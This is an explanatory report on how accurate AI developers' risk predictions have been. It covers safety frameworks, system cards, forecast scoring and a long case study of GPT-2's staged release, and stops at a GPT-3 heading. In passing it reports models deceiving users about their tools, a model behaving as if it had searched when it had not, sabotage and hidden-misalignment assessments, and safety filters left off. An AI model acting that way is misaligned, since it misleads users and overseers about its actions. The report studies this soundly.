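# How Accurate Have AI Developers Been About the Risks of Their Own Models?

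## What do AI developers predict about risk, and how can a prediction be scored?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish predictions about the dangers of their own models. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, for fear of misuse. The predictions have since become longer and more formal. A developer may warn that a model could help people make weapons, declare it safe enough to release, or state that it is below the level of ability at which the company has promised stronger precautions.

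Many of these predictions are now old enough to compare with what happened, and they can be wrong in two directions. An error is optimistic if the risk or harm proves greater or comes sooner than the developer said, and pessimistic if it proves smaller or comes later. A consistent bias in either direction would matter because lawmakers have begun to base rules on what developers write about themselves. An optimistic bias would also matter because it is what one would expect from self-deception, or believing something because one wants it to be true. Looking for a bias first requires a way to decide which predictions were right, which is harder than it sounds.

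### Where developers put their predictions

The most widely read statements appear in release posts, the announcements developers publish on their websites when they ship a model. These statements are also the hardest to test. In September 2026, in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time, "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". (An aligned model does what its makers and users intend.) The phrase contains no measure of alignment and no list of rivals, so it is hard to think of an event that would prove it false.

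A system card comes out with the model and reports the developer's safety tests and release decision. These documents have grown long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), invented facts, health advice, and whether the model deceives its users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the model's successor, has separate chapters on biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves AI. In these chapters, OpenAI checks whether the model reaches the levels of ability it calls High and Critical.

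Those labels come from a safety framework, a policy in which a company sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do when a model acquires them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, and that nine of them had defined capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which new precautions are required. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches High must have strong safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical must also have them during development. For biology, High means that the model gives novices meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021. Such help is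 called uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful or dual-use task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet.

The same model could be over OpenAI's threshold and under Meta's, because Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, a much higher bar than OpenAI's test of beating the tools of 2021. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. The wording now has legal weight, because California can fine a large developer up to $1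 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation.

The newest kind of document is the risk report, in which a developer makes its case for how large the catastrophic risk from its current models is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 was the first under the third version of its framework, and the company plans a new one every three to six months. A system card deals mainly with what one model can do. In the risk report, Anthropic also assesses its safeguards, covers all its models (including any that only its own staff use), and gives an overall rating for each of four dangers: sabotage by AI models, AI that automates research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. For each danger, it considers both how much its own models add to the risk from everyone else's and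 how large the risk would be if every developer behaved as it does. Readers need to know which of the two a sentence refers to, because a company can add little to a risk that is still large.

### Three kinds of statement

Almost everything in these documents that touches on danger falls under one of three headings, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

A harm forecast is a developer's statement that a current or upcoming model could cause or enable a given harm. In 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models without safeguards were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats" (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). The evidence for or against a harm forecast comes from what people later did with such models and from experiments on uplift.

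A safety claim is a statement that a model, or the protections around it, is safe enough to use or release. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Incidents after release count against such a claim, as does the discovery that a protection was weaker than the developer thought.

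A threshold claim is a statement that a model has or has not reached a capability level at which the developer promised stronger precautions. In February 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Opus 4.6 "not yet at the level of capability" where it could help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons.

One sentence can contain two of these claims. "On the cusp" is a forecast of harm, and it also implies that the models have not yet crossed the threshold. If they had already crossed it, the threshold claim would be wrong, but the forecast could still be right.

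A threshold claim can also be wrong without anyone coming to harm. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, because the result depends partly on the tools the testers gave it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. If a developer had claimed after the first test that the model could not exploit such flaws, the claim would have been false when it was published, and only later testing would have shown it. The best outcome evidence for a "not yet" claim is therefore usually a better test of the same model or a revision by the developer, rather than news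 of an attack.

### Scoring a forecast that has a number

Methods for scoring forecasts come from fields such as weather and politics, where forecasters state probabilities and soon learn the outcomes. The basic idea is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen.

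The usual single measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average of (f − o)² over all the forecasts, where f is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose a developer gives each of ten harms a 70% chance of happening within a year, and three happen. The score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The squared gap is 0.09 (0.3²) for each of the three harms that happened and 0.49 (0.7²) for each of the seven that didn't, so the developer scores 0.37. A rival who knew nothing about the individual harms and gave each a 30% chance would score much better, at 0.21, because the squared gaps would be 0.49 for the three and 0.09 for the seven. The developer was too pessimistic, expecting seven harms when only three happened.

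A flat 30% forecast for all ten harms is perfectly calibrated when three of them happen, but it is not much use for deciding which harm to prepare for. For this reason, the prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), which asks a language model to forecast world events, splits the Brier score into calibration and resolution. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Someone who had put 80% on the three harms that happened and 10% on the other seven would have scored 0.019. A developer knows its model better than outsiders do, so one would hope to see good resolution in its forecasts, and they should at least beat the flat guess.

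Until recently, AI developers had no track record of forecasts to score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) wrote in *Declare and Justify*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a good record of past forecasts would help people trust forecasts of future models' capabilities, but "currently these track records do not exist". They doubted there would be time to build one, since only a few generations of models might pass before the models became dangerous.

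Researchers at OpenAI have since tried to forecast small everyday failures rather than weapons risks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. AI graders measured how often the newer model misbehaved in each of 20 ways, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about its tools. The team used these rates as its forecast of how often the model would misbehave in public. For GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, the team fixed its forecasts before it looked at the real rates, though it had adjusted the method after the model came out.

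Over several releases, the forecasts were generally within two to five times the real rate. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed. The worst error was an underestimate of what the team calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team attributes this mostly to differences between the simulated setting and the real one.

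OpenAI's staff ran this study and OpenAI's models did the grading, so it is not an independent audit. But unlike other developer predictions, it has a number, a fixed way of checking that number afterwards, and a comparison with a naive guess, which the forecaster did not beat. OpenAI has begun to put such forecasts into its release documents. The GPT-6 Astra system card has a section forecasting misaligned behaviour when employees use Codex, the company's coding agent.

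### Why rare disasters hardly test a forecast

The predictions that people care about most concern events that have never happened, which makes them hard to score. Suppose that every release of a powerful model carries the same small, independent chance of a catastrophe, and that twenty releases go by without one. The probability of this is 0.82 if the chance is 1% per release (0.99^20) and 0.12 if it is 10% (0.90^20). Twenty releases without a catastrophe are therefore nearly seven times as probable under the 1% estimate, which is fair evidence against the 10% estimate.

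The run of releases without a catastrophe has probability 0.82 if the risk per release is 1%, and 0.98 if it is 0.1%. A tenfold difference in the risk of a catastrophe matters a great deal, but the record is only weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 330 releases without a catastrophe before the record was twenty times as probable under 0.1% as under 1%. No developer has released anywhere near that many frontier models, and models change so quickly that we would learn little about the first from the hundredth.

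The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for understating a rare risk. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and only the second term depends on the forecast. A forecast of 0.1% when the true chance is 1% adds only 0.009², or 0.000081, which is too small to notice. A logarithmic score, which Williams and colleagues used for their formal tests, responds to ratios and so penalizes a tenfold understatement more, but it also needs some events to occur. Their method has the same limitation. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million; the chance that it does is about one in ten.

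A catastrophe would give more evidence about a risk forecast's accuracy than a run of releases without one. A single catastrophe in twenty releases would be about nine times as probable at a 1% risk per release as at 0.1%. But the forecast was meant to help developers avoid learning from a catastrophe that the risk was high.

So the absence of disaster cannot usefully confirm a claim that catastrophic risk is very low, but outsiders can check the more ordinary statements that support the claim. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and listed among its protections real-time classifiers that monitor conversations with its stronger models for weapons content. Whether those classifiers were running is a factual question. If they were not, that part of the argument fails, even though the true risk is unknowable.

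### Other obstacles to a verdict

Few developers attach numbers to severe risks. They use words that have no agreed numerical meaning. In the summary of its February report, Anthropic rates one danger "very low", two "very low but not negligible", and the last "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Readers can roughly rank these ratings, but one may take "very low" to mean one in twenty and another one in a thousand, and twenty releases without incident would be weak evidence against either reading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 uses a finer scale. It bases its claim that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" on four narrower claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Because these grades are words rather than numbers, a critic can't check whether the four claims add up to the conclusion, or how far they depend on one another, and can only judge whether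 the conclusion seems about right.

Tracking changes in verbal risk ratings provides a weak test of their accuracy. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings went from "very low" in February to "low" in August. That change alone doesn't show that the February rating was wrong, because the company had newer models to assess by August and the risk may have risen. A revision is evidence of an earlier error only when it concerns the same models over the same period.

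A warning can prompt precautions that make it look wrong. If a developer forecasts that a model will help people make weapons, adds filters for that reason, and no weapon appears, the forecast looks too pessimistic when it may have been exactly right. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) calls this performative prediction: the forecast changes the thing it forecasts. Developers' frameworks have this effect by design, since crossing a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", and OpenAI's "on the cusp" referred to models before it had added protections. A fair test has to use a case the precautions didn't affect, such as a controlled experiment on the unprotected model, or a rival model of similar ability released with weaker safeguards.

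Harm that nobody detects has a similar effect. Suppose that five people misuse a model and that each has a 20% chance of discovery. The probability that all five stay hidden is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.33. A third of the time, the public record would show no misuse, and a correct harm forecast would be scored as a false alarm. The odds of discovery depend heavily on the developer, which holds the logs. In August 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap lasted eleven months, and according to ai.rud.is the company had not noticed it earlier. Anthropic then downgraded its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons. Unlike the change in the misalignment rating, this revision applies to the original period,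 so it counts against the February claim. An outsider scoring that claim in July would have had no reason to doubt it.

Precaution and concealment both make forecasts of harm look too pessimistic, and concealment also makes safety claims look more accurate than they were. A count of visible outcomes will therefore tend to overstate how often developers were too pessimistic and understate how often they were too optimistic.

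Some forecasts cannot be scored yet. A developer that says a future model "could" enable an attack has given no date, so the forecast can stay open forever. Forecasts about future models also depend on an unstated assumption about the order of events. As Barnett and Thiergart explain, the frameworks rely on milder warning abilities appearing before the dangerous ones, and early enough for testers to catch them. Nobody can yet show that this gap exists or how long it is, and the assumption may hold for several generations of models before it fails. The fairest way to treat an open forecast is to leave it open, even if it looks silly after two years. A dated forecast can be scored, and a developer that gives a date deserves credit for risking being wrong.

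Finally, famous predictions are a poor sample for judging accuracy. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website, grades what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. In August 2026 it listed twelve, had settled five, and counted one of the five as a hit. Bold predictions get more publicity and fail more often than modest ones, so a low hit rate is expected in this sample. The five settled predictions also concern what AI can do and whose work it will take over, and none is about danger. Publicity probably distorts the record of developers' risk claims in both directions. People retell warnings that didn't come true as hype, and assurances that fail make the news, while a system card that correctly reports a model below a threshold is soon forgotten. Famous cases therefore overstate how often developers are wrong, and it is hard to say how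 they affect the balance between false warnings and failed assurances.

Other developers predict nothing. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), 54,448 of the 64,116 model cards (short data sheets that come with models) with a section on risk, or about 85%, contained no substantive information about risk. In practice, the recorded predictions come from a few large companies that write at length. These companies may be more careful than the rest, and their longer documents also give critics more to examine.

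Related studies have looked at outsiders' predictions and findings. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which outside forecasters predicted benchmark results and real-world effects, including AI-enabled cyberattacks. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) covers 1,120 findings about leading models from outside testers between March 2023 and August 2026. Companies gave no specific public response to 154, or 86%, of the 179 findings that met the report's test for significant risk. This figure indicates how developers treat other people's warnings, but it doesn't show how accurate their own have been.

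### A rule for every case

Each claim needs its own verdict. The verdict should come only after the claim in the developer's own words, its date, its scope (which models, people and safeguards it covers) and the evidence on what happened, in that order.

A prediction should be scored against the thresholds in force when it was made, because developers can change them. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic updated two of its thresholds, the one for automated AI research and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons, so a claim from February should be judged by the earlier versions. A prediction should also be scored only under the conditions it covers. If a developer makes a claim about a model with its filters on, alarming behavior with the filters off doesn't make that claim false.

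The possible verdicts are these five.

| Verdict | For a harm forecast | For a safety or threshold claim |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | The harm came, at roughly the size and time the developer stated | People had a real chance to find contrary evidence and found none |
| Optimistic error | The harm proved greater than the developer said | Harm occurred that the claim excluded, a protection failed, or later tests put the model over the line |
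| Pessimistic error | The harm stayed away or proved much smaller, people were looking, and no precaution explains it | The developer declared a model dangerous or over a threshold, and later evidence shows it was not |
| Right risk at the wrong time | The harm came, but well outside the period or the generation of models in question | The model or its successors crossed the line clearly earlier or later than the developer said |
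| Cannot be scored | The claim is not yet due, too vague, or spoiled by precautions | Nobody could have seen the failure, or the event is too rare for the record to test |

The verdict "right risk at the wrong time" needs a note on direction, because the scoring is meant to show whether developers lean optimistic or pessimistic. A harm that arrived sooner than the developer predicted counts as an optimistic error, and one that arrived later counts as a pessimistic error. The verdict is still worth keeping separate, because a company that warned in 2019 of something that happened in 2023 made a different mistake from one that warned of something that never happened.

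The last column of the table also implies that many claims of very low catastrophic risk will be marked "cannot be scored". This may seem lenient to developers, but it also gives them no credit for an uneventful year, and the narrower statements behind those claims can still be scored separately.

The verdict also doesn't cover whether the developer's published evidence was good enough to support its conclusion, since a company can be right for poor reasons. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought that the survey was too small, that its questions were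 too coarse, and that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. It added that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

Under the rule above, the claim's verdict depends on what happened, and METR's complaint is recorded separately. The complaint may be more useful than the verdict for judging how a company thinks, since luck affects outcomes much more than it affects how the company handles evidence. METR found, among other things, that Anthropic had made a small arithmetic error by counting one missing survey answer as a negative.

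## Were the fears that held back GPT-2 borne out?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, or program that learns to predict the next word in a text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more, though it sometimes repeated itself or wrote about fires burning under water. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full model.

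### What OpenAI warned of

In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" people using such models for malicious purposes, and gave four:

- writing misleading news stories
- pretending to be other people on the internet
- mass-producing abusive or fake posts for social media
- mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money

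This is a cautious forecast of harm. It gives no date or probability, and OpenAI added that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". A claim that one can imagine a harm is almost impossible to get wrong. But developers normally shared their models in 2019, so withholding one implied that misuse was likely enough, and near enough, to justify departing from that practice. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later described the harms as something the company "saw as imminent and significant". That stronger claim is the one worth scoring, but its scope is ambiguous, because "these models" could mean GPT-2 or the whole family of systems that would follow it.

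OpenAI also predicted the effect of withholding GPT-2. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish the result, but it expected secrecy to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications.

### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI had promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. In May 2019 it adopted a policy of publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each, which it called staged release. The February version had 124 million parameters. A 355-million version followed in May, a 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Outside partners studied the larger versions before their public release.

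Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and her colleague Miles McCain tested the fear that GPT-2 could write convincing fake news in an experiment with 500 people, described in their *Foreign Affairs* article *Not Your Father's Bots*. They gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. Each participant read the two real paragraphs, followed by one of the three continuations or the rest of the real story. The real story was credible to 83% of its readers, compared with 72% for the best GPT-2 version and 58% for the worst. OpenAI quoted the 72% figure in August. Because that figure comes from the best of three texts that people had already picked out of 20, it is a fair measure of what a propagandist could do with GPT-2's help, but not of what GPT-2 could do unattended.

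A second study removed the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, and a script stripped out stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people each read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355M version, 6.72 for 774M and 6.91 for 1.5B, and the gap between the two largest was not statistically significant. In its November post, OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to the 774M version that was already public. That is a good argument for the final release, but it doesn't show that the 774M version was harmless. In August, OpenAI had written that the earlier results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

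*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) found that readers mostly couldn't tell GPT-2's news from human news, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. (Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time.) This makes the feared harm look smaller, but Kreps and McCain warned against taking too much comfort from it. In *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, a Brookings Institution commentary, they pointed out that Russia's propaganda in 2016 aimed to entrench opinions people already held, which an experiment that looks for changed minds would miss.

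Detecting GPT-2's text was harder than OpenAI's headline figure suggests. Its best detector caught about 95% of text from the full GPT-2, but the test used equal amounts of human and machine text, whereas most posts on a real website would have been human. If 100 out of 10,000 posts came from GPT-2, and the detector misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag 95 machine posts and 495 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

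Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism further trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. They compared the characteristic words and topics of the output with those of the sources. The output mostly matched the ideology of the sources, although one right-wing copy produced several lines arguing against Christianity before returning to attacks on Islam. This showed that an extremist group with some skill and a few suitable texts could misuse GPT-2, but not that any group had done so.

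To find out whether anyone was misusing GPT-2, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that people there discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding, and that the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers believed that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning had probably helped to attract the interest it feared. By November they had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code or documentation for either. They concluded that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought", and OpenAI announced that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

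The team admitted that its monitoring was much better at detecting amateurs on public forums than at detecting criminal organisations or state-backed groups, which had more reason to want GPT-2 and more ability to use it. The team also knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not report how those governments had used them.

### The objections, and the copies

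Many researchers disliked the decision from the first day. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, summarised the mostly negative academic reaction. Critics said that GPT-2 was a bigger version of something OpenAI had already published, and that the secrecy was a way to get attention. Outsiders can't easily test the publicity charge, because a sincere warning and a stunt would have produced much the same announcement. Others objected that OpenAI had broken the norms of science. "What you are doing is opposite of open," the researcher Anima Anandkumar told Clark in a tweet that Packt Hub collected, adding that OpenAI was spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility. OpenAI also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that the field had to start weighing the misuse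 of its models before releasing them.

The easiest objection to check was that secrecy wouldn't work. Howard estimated that anyone could train a copy in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error. He thought the delay would buy "some breathing room", but he worried that the people he feared most would still have the tool, because a foreign government could easily find $100,000 for a disinformation campaign while small organisations trying to defend against one might not. He did not reach an opinion on whether OpenAI should release the model.

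Howard's estimate was about right. In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University published a copy of the full-size model. Neither had worked on language modelling before, and the computing was worth about $50,000 at cloud prices, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2*.

By then OpenAI was itself citing replication as a reason for release. In May it had justified releasing the 355M version partly by saying that many groups could already train something similar. In August it reported having spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a full-size copy. By November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had already described. Larger models than GPT-2 had also come out since August, but OpenAI kept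 to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

Secrecy slowed the copying of GPT-2 for a while, as predicted. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, made a copy but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers, and the company Hugging Face held back some of its own models. But after about six months anyone could download a full-size copy, and the secrecy may have encouraged the people who made it.

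### Clark's own scoring, five years on

In June 2024 Clark, by then at Anthropic, revisited the episode in his newsletter. In *GPT-2 five years later*, he concluded that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly "with significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He also thought the harms had so far been less significant than OpenAI expected.

He added that OpenAI had missed what was probably the most disruptive use of language models, the mass production of low-grade content to make money online. The people doing this mostly want advertising revenue or sales, and nobody had thought to list them as malicious actors. OpenAI opened GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to outside developers in June 2020, and two years later it wrote that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

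Clark says OpenAI got the timing wrong because it had asked what an evil version of itself would do with the technology. Very few malicious groups are that skilled, so misuse grew only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. OpenAI's team had seen this coming by the end of 2019, and nine months of watching the forums seems to have improved its forecast considerably. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that November that an easy public interface could let unskilled people produce harmful text at scale. They called this "a substantial threat" and said it was hard to predict when it would arrive.

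He also suspects that the secrecy backfired by provoking people to build copies and prove OpenAI wrong. His examples are OpenGPT-2, Salesforce's CTRL and Grover, a fake-news generator from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The evidence is strongest for OpenGPT-2, whose makers said they built it because OpenAI refused to release its model. It is weaker for Grover, whose makers also held back their largest version at first and otherwise followed OpenAI's example.

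There are reasons to treat Clark's verdict carefully. He was judging his own forecast, he gave no examples or counts for any of the four misuses, and he was using the episode to argue against strict AI regulation, an argument that is stronger if past fears were exaggerated. But the admission embarrassed him and his former employer, and it agrees with what OpenAI's team had found by November 2019. He also conceded that OpenAI had tested only the claim about news. It had run no experiment to support the claim about impersonation.

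### A verdict on each misuse

OpenAI's caution can't explain the lack of visible misuse of GPT-2. OpenAI held back the full model for only nine months, the 355M and 774M versions were public for part of that time, and anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019. People have had ample opportunity to do the damage OpenAI feared, if GPT-2 was capable of it.

| Misuse named in February 2019 | GPT-2 itself | The models that followed |
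|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Pessimistic error, though state-backed use could have gone unseen | Right risk at the wrong time (late) |
| Impersonating others online | Cannot be scored | Right risk at the wrong time (late) |
| Abusive or faked social media content | Pessimistic error | Right risk at the wrong time (late) |
| Spam and phishing | Pessimistic error, the clearest of the four | Right risk at the wrong time (late) |

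OpenAI was right that GPT-2 could write convincing fake news, and the Cornell experiments support this. But no fake news campaign using GPT-2 appeared. The verdict that this harm didn't occur is less secure than the verdicts on social media and spam, because the likeliest users were governments, whose activity OpenAI could hardly see.

Impersonation mostly takes place in private messages, which forum monitoring doesn't cover, and nobody had tested whether GPT-2 could imitate a particular person well enough to fool someone who knew them. The lack of known cases is therefore very weak evidence that the fear of impersonation was unfounded.

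People had the means to abuse GPT-2 on social media. Developers built Reddit and Discord bots on it within months, and one group of researchers trained the smallest version to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that passed as human-written. OpenAI still found no large-scale abuse.

Spammers are the people most likely to discuss their tools on open forums, and they need little skill if someone else writes the software. OpenAI monitored those forums and found discussion but no code, which is about the best evidence one could expect that spammers weren't using GPT-2. One reason may be that GPT-2 wasn't good enough. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still difficult to make a language model produce convincing template messages consistently without a person checking them.

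The right-hand column depends largely on Clark's judgement of the four misuses as a group. OpenAI gave no date for them, so "late" also assumes that it expected them soon. Clark's word "imminent" supports that assumption, as does the team's admission that the threats were less immediate than it had thought. The scoring rule counts a late harm towards pessimism, so the whole table leans towards pessimism. Clark also says that OpenAI missed money-driven content, an omission that leans towards optimism, but it gets no verdict because the forecast was about malicious uses.

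### Was the caution a mistake?

OpenAI came close to saying so in March 2025. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it explained that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, to arrive in a sudden jump. The only way to prepare, on that view, was to practise by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI gave GPT-2 as its example. It now expects gradual progress and prefers iterative deployment, releasing systems, learning from how people use them and fixing problems along the way.

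Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped plan the GPT-2 release, accused the company of rewriting its history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He argued that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said no part of the release depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. He worried more that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who raised a concern would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to delay a release. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

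The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the main point. In its announcement, OpenAI gave misuse and publication norms as its reasons for withholding the full model, and did not mention a sudden jump to AGI. But the documents don't support everything he said. In February, OpenAI only refused to publish the full model and promised to revisit the question. The plan for a staged release came in May. OpenAI's idea that GPT-2 was practice also has some basis. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Clark said that a field hoping to build AGI would need historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

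OpenAI seems to have noticed the problem with its account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the post as saying that OpenAI "didn't release the model", but the version now on OpenAI's website reads "initially didn't release the model". OpenAI's recent conduct is also closer to its handling of GPT-2 in 2019 than the post suggests. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described pausing internal access to a model after it failed in unexpected ways, then restoring limited access with new safeguards. It presented this as a success for iterative deployment.

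A precaution can be sensible even if the harm never happens. Delaying GPT-2 was worthwhile if p × r × H was greater than C, where p is the chance that immediate release would lead to serious misuse, r is the share of the harm that a delay would prevent, H is the size of the harm and C is the loss caused by the delay. If p was 5% and r was 20%, for example, H had to be more than 100 times C.

Mowshowitz's defence is mostly about p. The critics wanted OpenAI to release a new kind of model immediately, when nobody knew what people would do with it, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. He writes that the fears "look silly now, but that's hindsight". This seems right for February 2019, because OpenAI had no record of misuse to consult and waiting a few months would let it start one.

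Delaying the release of the full GPT-2 probably stopped very few people from misusing it. A rich attacker could have paid to train a copy, and the amateurs OpenAI watched lacked the skill to do much with any version. The delay could have stopped people who had the skill to use a ready-made model but too little money to train one. OpenAI found no sign that anyone in that group was close to a working tool.

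The harm from the delay, C, was modest. Vanya Cohen, one of the students behind OpenGPT-2, argued that the delay mainly slowed down defenders, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output. OpenAI's later results partly contradict this. Its best detector was built on RoBERTa, a different company's model, and it beat a detector built on a GPT-2 of similar size. Defenders therefore needed samples of GPT-2's writing more than they needed GPT-2, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each version in May. But retraining the model made detection harder, and defenders needed the model itself to study how attackers might do that. Clark thinks the backlash against the delay also did harm by leading to extra copies of GPT-2, though that harm is difficult to measure.

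The case for holding GPT-2 back also weakened during the year. In February the delay was a precaution with little downside against a risk nobody understood, though it probably prevented little. By the end of August anyone could download OpenGPT-2, and holding back the original for another ten weeks or so protected almost nobody. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report, later wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that some people still recommend staged release, and that serious research on a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years. As an example of how staged release can fail, she cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its makers opened to the public as an online service in 2022 before publishing the model itself. Someone leaked the model after 12 days.

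## What misuse did developers expect from chatbots, and what did they find?

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Unlike GPT-2, it could not be downloaded. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers through an application programming interface (API) and got text back. OpenAI could therefore monitor how people used the model, cut off their access, and compare the misuse it had predicted with the misuse it found.

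### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3

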